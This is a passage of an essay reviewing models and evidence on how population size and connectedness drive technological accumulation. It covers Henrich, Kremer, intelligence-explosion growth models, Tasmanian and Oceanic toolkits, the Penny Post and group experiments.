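Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that dense connections can also slow invention. When a problem has several possible solutions, a well-connected population may adopt the one that works best early on and improve it so quickly that nobody develops the others. In their example, electric cars made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Henry Ford's Model T arrived in 1908, beat them on price and range, and nearly eliminated them from American roads for a century. Partly separate groups can develop several solutions for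 long enough to compare them. This problem cannot arise in Henrich's 2004 model, because it ranks every technique on a single scale, so copying the current best performer is always the right choice.

A bigger stock of ideas also gives people more combinations to try, but most combinations are useless. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, simulated people who invent by combining up to three items at a time. Ten items allow 285 combinations, and a hundred allow 176,850. Simulated populations that searched at random soon stopped making progress, because the number of combinations outgrew their ability to test them. Populations whose members copied the most successful individual got further before stalling. They did about twice as well again when members could also learn which kinds of item tend to work together, so that someone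 who had painted a log red might try blue paint.

Yaman and colleagues then gave the same task to 1,243 people. Some saw pictures of familiar things, such as stones and branches, and could use what they already knew about them. Others saw abstract symbols instead, with the same hidden rules, and did no better than a program that chose at random, even when they could learn from one another. More people and more links supply more candidates, but a group also needs some knowledge of which ones to try. People inherit much of that knowledge from their culture, so it too is a product of earlier accumulation.

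### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Henrich's model takes population size as given. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, let it change with technology, so that more people produce more ideas, which in turn support a larger population.

He began with a simple account of output:

output = A × p^a × land^(1−a)

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population, and a is a number below one. Land is fixed, so crowding lowers income per person. Population grows until income falls to the level at which births and deaths balance. Better technology raises the number of people who can live at that income. If a is two-thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people.

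Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Once somebody has made an invention, everyone can use it at no extra cost of invention. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to the population:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is the inventiveness of one person. Population follows technology, so its growth rate also rises with its size:

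growth rate of p = g × p ÷ (1 − a)

In Kremer's model, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth the doubling time is constant. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date passed, a little over eight billion people were alive.

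Kremer found that historical population figures fit his simple model until recent times, and he explained the later slowdown in population growth with a fuller version. In that version, population takes time to respond to new technology, so income rises when technology improves quickly enough. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. New ideas then raise income instead of population, which weakens the feedback between population and technology.

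Kremer and Henrich agree that larger populations improve their technology faster, but they differ greatly on how much faster. In Kremer's simple model, a population of a million improves its technology a thousand times as fast as a population of a thousand. In Henrich's model, with α/β at 6, it improves its skill less than six times as fast. People in Kremer's model also never lose technology, whereas in Henrich's a small group has to struggle to keep the skill it has.

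### The idea production function

Kremer also considered a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed. Most recent models of AI research use some version of it:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

- **A** is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- **S** is research effort, often the number of researchers.
- **θ** is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
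- **λ** describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.75, they produce only 1.68 times as much, for example because they duplicate each other's work.
- **φ** describes how existing technology affects the next discovery. It is positive if earlier ideas and tools help more than the using up of easy discoveries hurts, and negative if the reverse is true.

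Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator of this fraction rises whenever technology improves. The growth rate then falls if the number of researchers stays constant, even if they add as much technology each year as before. To keep the growth rate constant, the number of researchers has to grow (1−φ)/λ times as fast as technology.

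*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and the equivalent of φ = −1.4 for technology in the economy as a whole, so technology grows by 1 per cent a year only if research effort grows by 3.2 per cent. By the time technology has doubled, the research workforce has to be about nine times as large, and a population of fixed size cannot sustain that growth for long.

Kremer's rough estimates were φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, which would require research effort to grow only half as fast as technology. One reason for the gap is that he counted the whole population as potential inventors, and the number of professional researchers has grown much faster. A λ above 1 means that people make one another more productive, through specialisation or closer contact, as in the collective brain hypothesis. In models of AI research, λ is usually 1 or less.

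### When machines do the research

Kremer's loop weakened because richer people stopped having more children. Automated researchers could close it again. If better software lets each chip do twice as much research work, the same chips can run twice as large a workforce. S then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for three values, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

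| λ + φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 16% shorter | 11 weeks | 5.2 years |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times as large. In the last row, any number of doublings takes at most 6.3 years, so in theory A becomes infinite within that time.

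The condition for accelerating growth is therefore that λ + φ is greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and many other works express the same condition as a ratio, the "returns to research":

r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Growth accelerates when r is above 1. For example, r is 1.5 if λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5. Ideas get harder to find in this case, so the growth rate from a team of fixed size would fall, but the automated workforce expands fast enough to more than compensate.

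Progress can also be very fast without a feedback loop of this strength. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses values that make λ + φ equal to −0.65, so a loop that relied on A alone would fade quickly. The paper instead assumes that growth in AI multiplies research effort by five every year. After a decade, technology is about 50 times its starting level, a gain that would otherwise have taken more than 300 years. This result requires a continuing source of extra effort, such as new chips.

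In models of AI research, A usually stands for software efficiency, and doubling it does not double a machine's intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) might bring only linear growth in new capabilities. An explosion in A could then look like steady progress in tests of what the machines can do.

### Experiments, scarce compute and waiting

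The calculation so far includes only the thinking involved in research, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore divides research effort into cognitive labour and compute for experiments. Machines contribute labour equal to A × K/c, where K is the compute available for running them and c is a constant that converts it into human-equivalent labour. Better software increases this labour by raising A, but it does not directly increase the compute left for experiments.

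The outcome depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose first that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that effort is the square root of their product. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, doubling A multiplies effort by only 1.41, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ/2 + φ > 1. If λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, the sum is 0.875, which is less than 1, so each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the last. If experiments weren't needed, each doubling would take 16 per cent less time than the last.

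If thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, effort can be modelled as the harmonic mean of the two. When they start equal and only labour grows, a thousandfold increase nearly doubles effort, and no increase can more than double it. The automated workforce grows without limit while effort levels off, so the growth rate of technology falls as it would with a fixed number of researchers. The same reasoning applies to medicine or farming, where patients and field plots take the place of chips.

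Better researchers may also find ways to learn more from each experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, though researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments.

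Some steps take time however many researchers there are. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the models give too little weight to the physical time each cycle of improvement takes. He thinks accelerating growth would probably end once that time could not get any shorter. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for leading models can take three months or more. In the last row of the table, the ninth doubling takes exactly three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, acceleration would stop there, and A would keep growing sixteenfold a year. Growth would still be very fast, but it could not become infinite. Improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch might shorten the cycle.

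### Yudkowsky's case for accelerating returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

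The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reactor's output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An economy that must build new chip factories to benefit from better AI resembles a reactor that depends on delayed neutrons. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software would not have this delay. Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain the mathematics, not as evidence about AI.

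He described three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and no single system dominates. In the "intelligence explosion", a machine improves itself so effectively that it outpaces the rest of the economy.

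One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the third possibility comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that substantial gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort, though he acknowledged that this was a great simplification.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the collective brain hypothesis. Henrich and Muthukrishna believe that the human lineage gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years mainly because the extra neurons helped people learn from one another. If so, much of what *Homo sapiens* achieved came from accumulated culture, and the fossil record cannot show how much a better brain would achieve by itself. The time natural selection took also does not show how hard the same improvement would be for an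 engineer.

Yudkowsky's other argument is stronger. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for thousands of years, but they have never been able to use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic procedures. A machine could do all of this to itself. Henrich's and Kremer's models leave out such improvements, so values of λ and φ taken from human history may be too low for machines. Yudkowsky identifies a new source of growth but doesn't estimate how large the return would be.

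### Thorstad's objections and recent estimates

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18, whereas intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence, not just a demonstration that such growth is possible. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off, as world population did.

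He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first, and cites a review that found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Chips continued to improve on schedule over those years despite falling research productivity, because companies put far more people and money into research. In the idea production function, research gets harder in this sense whenever φ is below 1, which holds for both the 0.7 and the 1.25 row of the table if λ is 0.75. The outcome therefore depends on whether automated effort grows faster than the difficulty, not on falling productivity alone. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) take this approach in *Rebooting the Singularity*, their reply to recent sceptics. They model mathematically the conditions under which strong growth would occur,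 and conclude that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he found that several of Bostrom's arguments merely describe AI improving rapidly or restate the hypothesis. A growth model can also restate the hypothesis, because anyone who sets λ + φ to 1.25 has already assumed an explosion and uses the equation only to calculate its timing.

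Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the returns from past progress in software. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data from a period when people did most of the research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* surveys the evidence and describes accelerating returns in software as possible but not established.

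Most of these models also have the weakness of measuring research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and instead models AI progress as having two effects. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is the amount of research it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

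Research needs all its tasks done, so the tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on its output. With Tadepalli's value for how well tasks can replace one another, unlimited compute would multiply output by about 6 if AI could do half the tasks, and by about 370 if it could do 90 per cent. Better efficiency brings output closer to the ceiling without raising the ceiling. Better capability raises the ceiling, but a fixed amount of compute then has to cover more tasks. An explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

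Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the runs ended in an explosion. He did not model shortages of compute for experiments or training, and including them could only make an explosion less likely.

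The result depends most on how fast software is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

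## Evidence from archaeology, ethnography and economic history

Henrich and Kremer built their models to explain real societies, so researchers can check them against the past. Both models imply that a society with more people in contact produces more technology. Henrich's also implies that a society can lose technology when it loses people or contact. The two implications need different evidence, and most of it comes from a few societies that differ in many ways at once.

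### When tools outgrew a single inventor

Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. They broke toolmaking down into "procedural units", the separate kinds of step a maker has to carry out. To see how complex toolmaking can get without inherited technique, they looked at tools used by other primates, beginners' attempts at chipping stone, and stones flaked at random. These involved one to six units.

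According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. For the next 1.2 million years it took four to seven units, barely more than a beginner manages. The range then widened to five to 18 units after about 600,000 years ago. Hearths and stone blades fixed to handles also appear in this later period.

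The baseline is rough, because a gifted person with a lifetime to practise might get further than a beginner in a short experiment. Wood, hides and knowledge of plants rarely survive, so cumulative culture could also be much older than stone tools indicate. Human brains were still growing 600,000 years ago, so better brains may explain part of this first rise. The claim that tools improved while brains stayed the same can apply only to later periods.

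### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea flooded the land bridge and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items, according to Henrich. Their nearest neighbours on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

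The evidence that Tasmanians lost technology comes from excavations, since a short list of tools could also mean that they never had the rest. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and 15 in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at around the same time, although fish had apparently supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. Stone tools became smaller and finer. Henrich's model predicts this mixture of gains and losses in a shrunken pool of learners. He estimated the pool at 800 to 1,000 people and assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else.

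Some archaeologists have argued that giving up fishing and warm clothing was a sensible response to Tasmania's cold coast. Henrich countered by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate ten degrees further south and ate similar animals, but had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. Climate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the comparison covers only two places.

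*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes that there was any general decline and says that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and watertight shelters, and mining and trading ochre, all of which are harder. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in the later layers and fish bones do not.

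The slow decline is also hard to explain with the model, in which a group well below the threshold size loses skill in every generation. Bone tools took roughly 200 generations to dwindle and disappear. The model can produce a decline that slow only if the population was just below the threshold.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen's team in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on this one case. Bone tools certainly disappeared, and isolation may well have been the reason. The evidence for the longer list of "lost" Tasmanian technologies is much weaker.

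### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost tools far more quickly and later got them back (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011, *The cultural niche*). In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew the most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When the explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered with the group in 1853 and 1861, they found no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, which are pronged fishing spears. The snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. People could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in local streams. In about 1862 a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit began using them again.

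This is better evidence of harmful loss than the Tasmanian case, because outsiders saw the group without the tools and the group took them up again when it could. But the skills were lost because the few people who had them died, whereas in Henrich's model skills erode through generations of imperfect copying. Any small group faces the same danger. The group recovered the tools without growing in population, and needed only a few visitors who still had the knowledge.

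In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), the anthropologist Dwight Read disputes that the Arctic, Tasmanian or Oceanic evidence supports the model. Local conditions could account for some of the Arctic losses, since kayaks, for example, are of little use when summers are too icy for open water. But ice would not explain why people stopped building warm entrances to their houses.

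### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer applied the same reasoning to regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, leaving them with little or no technological contact: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island in the strait between Tasmania and the mainland. Everyone still lived by hunting and gathering, so Kremer could assume that population density was about the same everywhere and that larger regions had more people. If his model is right, the larger regions should then have advanced faster technologically and become more densely populated.

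By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer's figures put population density at about 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

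Reverse causation is less of a worry than usual in this test, because the sea determined each region's land area and better technology could not have caused the differences. But there are only five regions, and they differ in much besides size. The Old World, for instance, had nearly all the large animals that people have domesticated. The ranking by density is also doubtful at the lower end. If Tasmania had 4,000 people, the figure Henrich uses, its density was 0.06 per square kilometre, more than double Kremer's figure for mainland Australia, much of which is desert. Early colonists' estimates of the Tasmanian population ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000.

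### Ten fishing toolkits in Oceania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd carried out the best-known statistical test of whether larger populations have more complex tools. Two earlier studies had found no effect of population, but both used groups on continents, where nobody had measured contact between neighbours. Islands have clearer boundaries, so Kline and Boyd compared ten Oceanic societies that lived by fishing and farming. They counted the tools each society used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact, and the parts in each tool. A plain stick counts as one part, and a spear with a shaft, a point and a binding counts as three.

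| Society | Population | Contact with other groups | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
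| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

In these data, a population ten times as large has about 1.9 times as many kinds of tool. The correlation between the logarithms of population and tool count is 0.81. If population and tool count were unrelated, a sample of ten populations would show a correlation that strong only about once in 200 tries. Hawaii is an extreme case, but leaving it out lowers the correlation only to 0.72.

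The pattern for contact is weaker. Four of the five high-contact societies had more kinds of tool than expected for their population, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. Assigning the "high" and "low" labels at random would produce a match at least that good about one time in ten.

Ten societies are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.95. Most of these societies also descend from the same seafaring settlers and inherited some of the same fishing gear, so they are not ten independent cases. If they were equivalent to only five, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.81 about one time in ten.

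Better fishing gear can also feed more people, so better tools could be the cause of a larger population rather than the result. This is less of a problem on islands than elsewhere. Hawaii had far more people than Tikopia mainly because it has thousands of times as much land, and tools don't affect land area. But a larger island may also have more kinds of coast to fish, which would require more kinds of tools whatever the population.

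### Foragers, farmers and the risk of hunger

Mark Collard, an archaeologist and one of Vaesen's co-authors, has tested a rival explanation, the risk hypothesis, with several teams. It holds that people make elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation. A specialised harpoon may be worth weeks of work in a cold place with a short summer, while a simple spear is enough where food is available all year.

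In 2005, Collard and two colleagues tested whether the toolkits of 20 hunter-gatherer groups varied with temperature, plant growth, diet, how often people moved, and population. Only temperature and plant growth had a significant effect, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Causes of Toolkit Variation Among Hunter-Gatherers*. The review *Tool use as adaptation* reports that a later study of North American hunter-gatherers by Collard and others also favoured risk as the explanation for differences in toolkits.

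Farmers and herders showed the opposite pattern. In *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2012) compared 45 such groups and found that none of their measures of risk predicted the groups' toolkits. A year later, in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard's team found that population size did predict toolkits. Among 40 groups, it accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. It remained the only significant factor when the team added measures of risk.

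Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other explanation. Only two supported an effect of population: Kline and Boyd's, and one of Collard's on food producers. Four of the other six found a link only with environmental risk. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* that population size is a poor guide to the Stone Age, when everybody was a hunter-gatherer.

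Henrich and colleagues object that these tests used census counts of each group, when the theory concerns everyone who shares information. Suppose one band has 500 members and another has 5,000, and both learn freely from the same network of 50,000 people. The model then predicts equally good tools in both. Hunter-gatherers often visit and marry into neighbouring groups, so relying on census counts could easily hide a real effect. But this explanation needs independent measurements of contact, because without them a defender of the theory could excuse any negative result by supposing that the groups were in touch.

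Small samples are a further reason for caution. If population mattered as much to hunter-gatherers as it did to the farmers in Collard's study, a sample of 20 groups would miss the effect about one time in three. The six negative results are also weaker evidence than six results from separate teams would be, because several came from the same team. Even so, a moderately strong effect should have appeared in some of these studies.

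### Who copies whom

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that people learn from the most skilled person available. Many field studies describe children in small societies learning mainly from their parents. In Vaesen's simulations, larger populations were no more skilful than smaller ones if everyone copied only a parent or if everyone copied only the majority.

Henrich and colleagues reply that these are extreme cases. Henrich's original model already allowed for a good deal of learning from parents, and population still mattered in it. They say the field studies show that children learn first from their parents and later update their skills when they see someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters. If people copy only their parents, this kind of improvement is impossible, and that seems less realistic than Henrich's assumption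 that everyone can find the single best teacher.

*On the Absence of a Correlation Between Population Size and 'Toolkit Size' in Ethnographic Hunter–Gatherers* (2018), by the theoretical biologist Kenichi Aoki, argued that much of the dispute arose because the best-known models predict how skilled people are at one task, whereas fieldworkers count how many kinds of tool a group has. Aoki used a model of the number of tools, which predicted larger toolkits in larger populations under many patterns of copying, including learning only from parents and following the majority. This weakens Vaesen's theoretical objection, but it makes the lack of a correlation in the field data more puzzling, because the predicted effect no longer depends on an unusual way of learning. Possible explanations include unmeasured contact between groups, as Henrich and colleagues propose, and environmental differences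 that outweigh the effect of population.

Even if researchers found a strong correlation everywhere, copying might not be the cause. Larger societies have full-time specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get far more practice than people who must do everything. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two positive studies accounted for this. The objection matters a great deal for Henrich's model but less for the broader argument about civilisation, since larger populations make specialisation possible.

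### How hunter-gatherers are connected

Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020) measured contact directly in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*. Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines wore wristband sensors for a month, and once an hour each sensor recorded which others were within three metres. These records produced two networks, one of 53 adults in seven forest camps and one of 37 adults in three coastal camps. In the forest, 59 per cent of possible pairs within a camp met at least once, compared with 28 per cent of pairs from different camps.

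The researchers then simulated invention on these networks. In each round, two people combined three medicines and might discover a better one. Discoveries followed two separate lines, A and B, and the final medicine required advanced ingredients from both. The simulation ended when a pair found the final medicine. The table gives the average number of rounds this took over 1,000 runs.

| Who learns of each discovery | Forest | Coast |
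|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a fully connected group of the same size | 510 | 699 |
| Everyone the two discoverers meet, in the real network | 177 | 517 |
| Only the discoverers' close relatives, in the real network | 61 | 99 |

The fully connected groups were slowest because everybody heard of the first success at once. If that success was on line A, the new medicine was better than anything on line B, so people stopped exploring B. In the real networks, different families and camps kept both lines going until somebody who moved between camps combined the two. Henrich and Muthukrishna described the same danger in their example of early electric cars.

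The study simulated inventions spreading through real contact networks. Migliano and colleagues used a task that nobody could finish without combining two traditions, so partial separation helped. If a single line of improvements had led to the final medicine, telling everyone at once might well have been fastest. The results show that more links are not always better, but they do not show that population is unimportant. In simulations of single camps, larger camps also tended to finish sooner.

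The study also compares its simulation with real medicinal knowledge. BaYaka hunter-gatherers in central Africa use 32 medicinal plants between them, but nobody in the sample knew all 32. When knowledge is divided this way, a group can know more than any one member remembers, but it can also lose part of that knowledge when a few people die.

### Cheaper letters

Economic historians have an advantage over archaeologists because they can sometimes find a change in contact that was not caused by a particular town's inventiveness. Until 1840 the British Post Office charged by distance. A single-sheet letter cost fourpence for up to 15 miles and a shilling (12 pence) for nearly 300. The Uniform Penny Post then cut the price to a penny anywhere in the country, a fall of threepence between neighbouring towns and elevenpence between London and Newcastle.

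In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues used these uneven reductions in the cost of communication to study how it affected science and technology. They tracked scientific exchange through citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal, and new technology through patents. They found that cheaper communication increased the exchange of scientific knowledge and the development of new ideas.

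Britain's population and people's brains did not change when the stamps went on sale, so this is closer to a test of connectivity alone than any comparison of islands. The main difficulty is that railways spread rapidly in the same decade and also made distant towns easier to reach, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers separated the effects of post and rail. The citations also come from one elite journal, whose authors already knew how to use what they read.

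Quartz's *What a 19th century post office reform teaches us about urban innovation* describes a study which found that US cities with reformed post offices were about 50 per cent more likely to produce any joint patents. In cities where inventors were already filing joint patents, reform raised the number by 25 per cent in the following years.

### Surnames and patents

The collective brain hypothesis also holds that people invent more when they think differently from one another. Posch, Schulz and Henrich (2026) tested this in *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation*, using patents from US counties between 1850 and 1940. They used the variety of surnames in a county to measure how many cultural backgrounds its people came from.

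A booming town attracts both immigrants and inventors, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked for changes in surnames that owed little to a county's inventiveness. They combined national swings in immigration with the local conditions that drew immigrants. If many Norwegians arrived in America just as a county was opening up to settlers, for example, that county would gain Norwegian surnames largely through an accident of timing.

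Posch and colleagues found that greater diversity led to more and better patents. It also raised the output of individual inventors, so the inventions newcomers brought with them do not fully explain the effect. In the 2024 version of the paper, *How Social Structure Drives Innovation*, they suggest that diversity brought people with different skills and perspectives into contact.

The method removes reverse causation only if the timing of immigration had no other lasting effect on invention. For example, a county that opened up during an immigration boom may also have gained more investment. Surnames are also an indirect measure, since they show where a person's family came from, not whom that person talked to. Anna Kremer (2025) found a similar association between surnames and patents in German municipalities in *How local diversity in Germany affects innovation*, using a 1996 telephone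 book and lists of First World War casualties. The association alone cannot show whether a mixture of people made the local economy more inventive or an inventive economy attracted them.

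## Experiments with groups of people

The societies in the last section differed in climate, land and history as well as in population. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to large or small groups at random, which makes it much easier to tell what caused a difference in results. However, a laboratory "society" may have only four members and last for half an hour.

### Generations in an afternoon

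*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, reviews the usual designs. In a chain, one person attempts a task and passes the result to the next, who passes on a new version, so each person stands for a generation. In a group, several people work at the same time and can look at one another's results. Some experimenters also replace the members of a group one by one. Once all the original members have left, anything the group still knows must have passed from one member to another.

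Some tasks have a simple score, such as how far a paper plane flies. Others require players to make discoveries in a certain order. In one game, players build virtual totem poles. They have to discover stone tools before they can make an axe, which they need to carve the wood. Such tasks imitate how one invention makes the next one possible.

### Arrowheads and fishing nets

The biologist Maxime Derex and three colleagues published a well-known test of group size in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew the tools in a computer game. The net was harder to make but could catch more food. The students played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and saw their teammates' designs and scores after each round.

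Most players began with tools worse than those in the video. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were at least as good as the video's. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of adding people may have levelled off.

Larger groups were also less likely to stop making nets altogether. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a person playing alone would have had an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. If group members behaved independently, the chance that none of them made a net would be 0.8 raised to the power of the group's size. The table compares this prediction with the results.

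| Group size | Number of groups | Groups making no nets in the last round | Number expected from independent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The match is close enough that the number of people alone can account for the result. A group of 16 usually kept the net because at least one of its members did. Individuals in larger groups made nets slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

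Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. That conclusion depends heavily on how one person is assumed to behave. Estimated from the pairs' results, a person's chance of making only arrowheads is 73 per cent rather than 80. At that rate, about four or five of the 36 larger groups should have lost the net, and eight did. The dispute is therefore about three or four groups, too few to settle whether being in a large group makes a person better or worse at the harder task. Both sides can accept that a skill is safer when more people have a chance of keeping it.

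### One teacher or five

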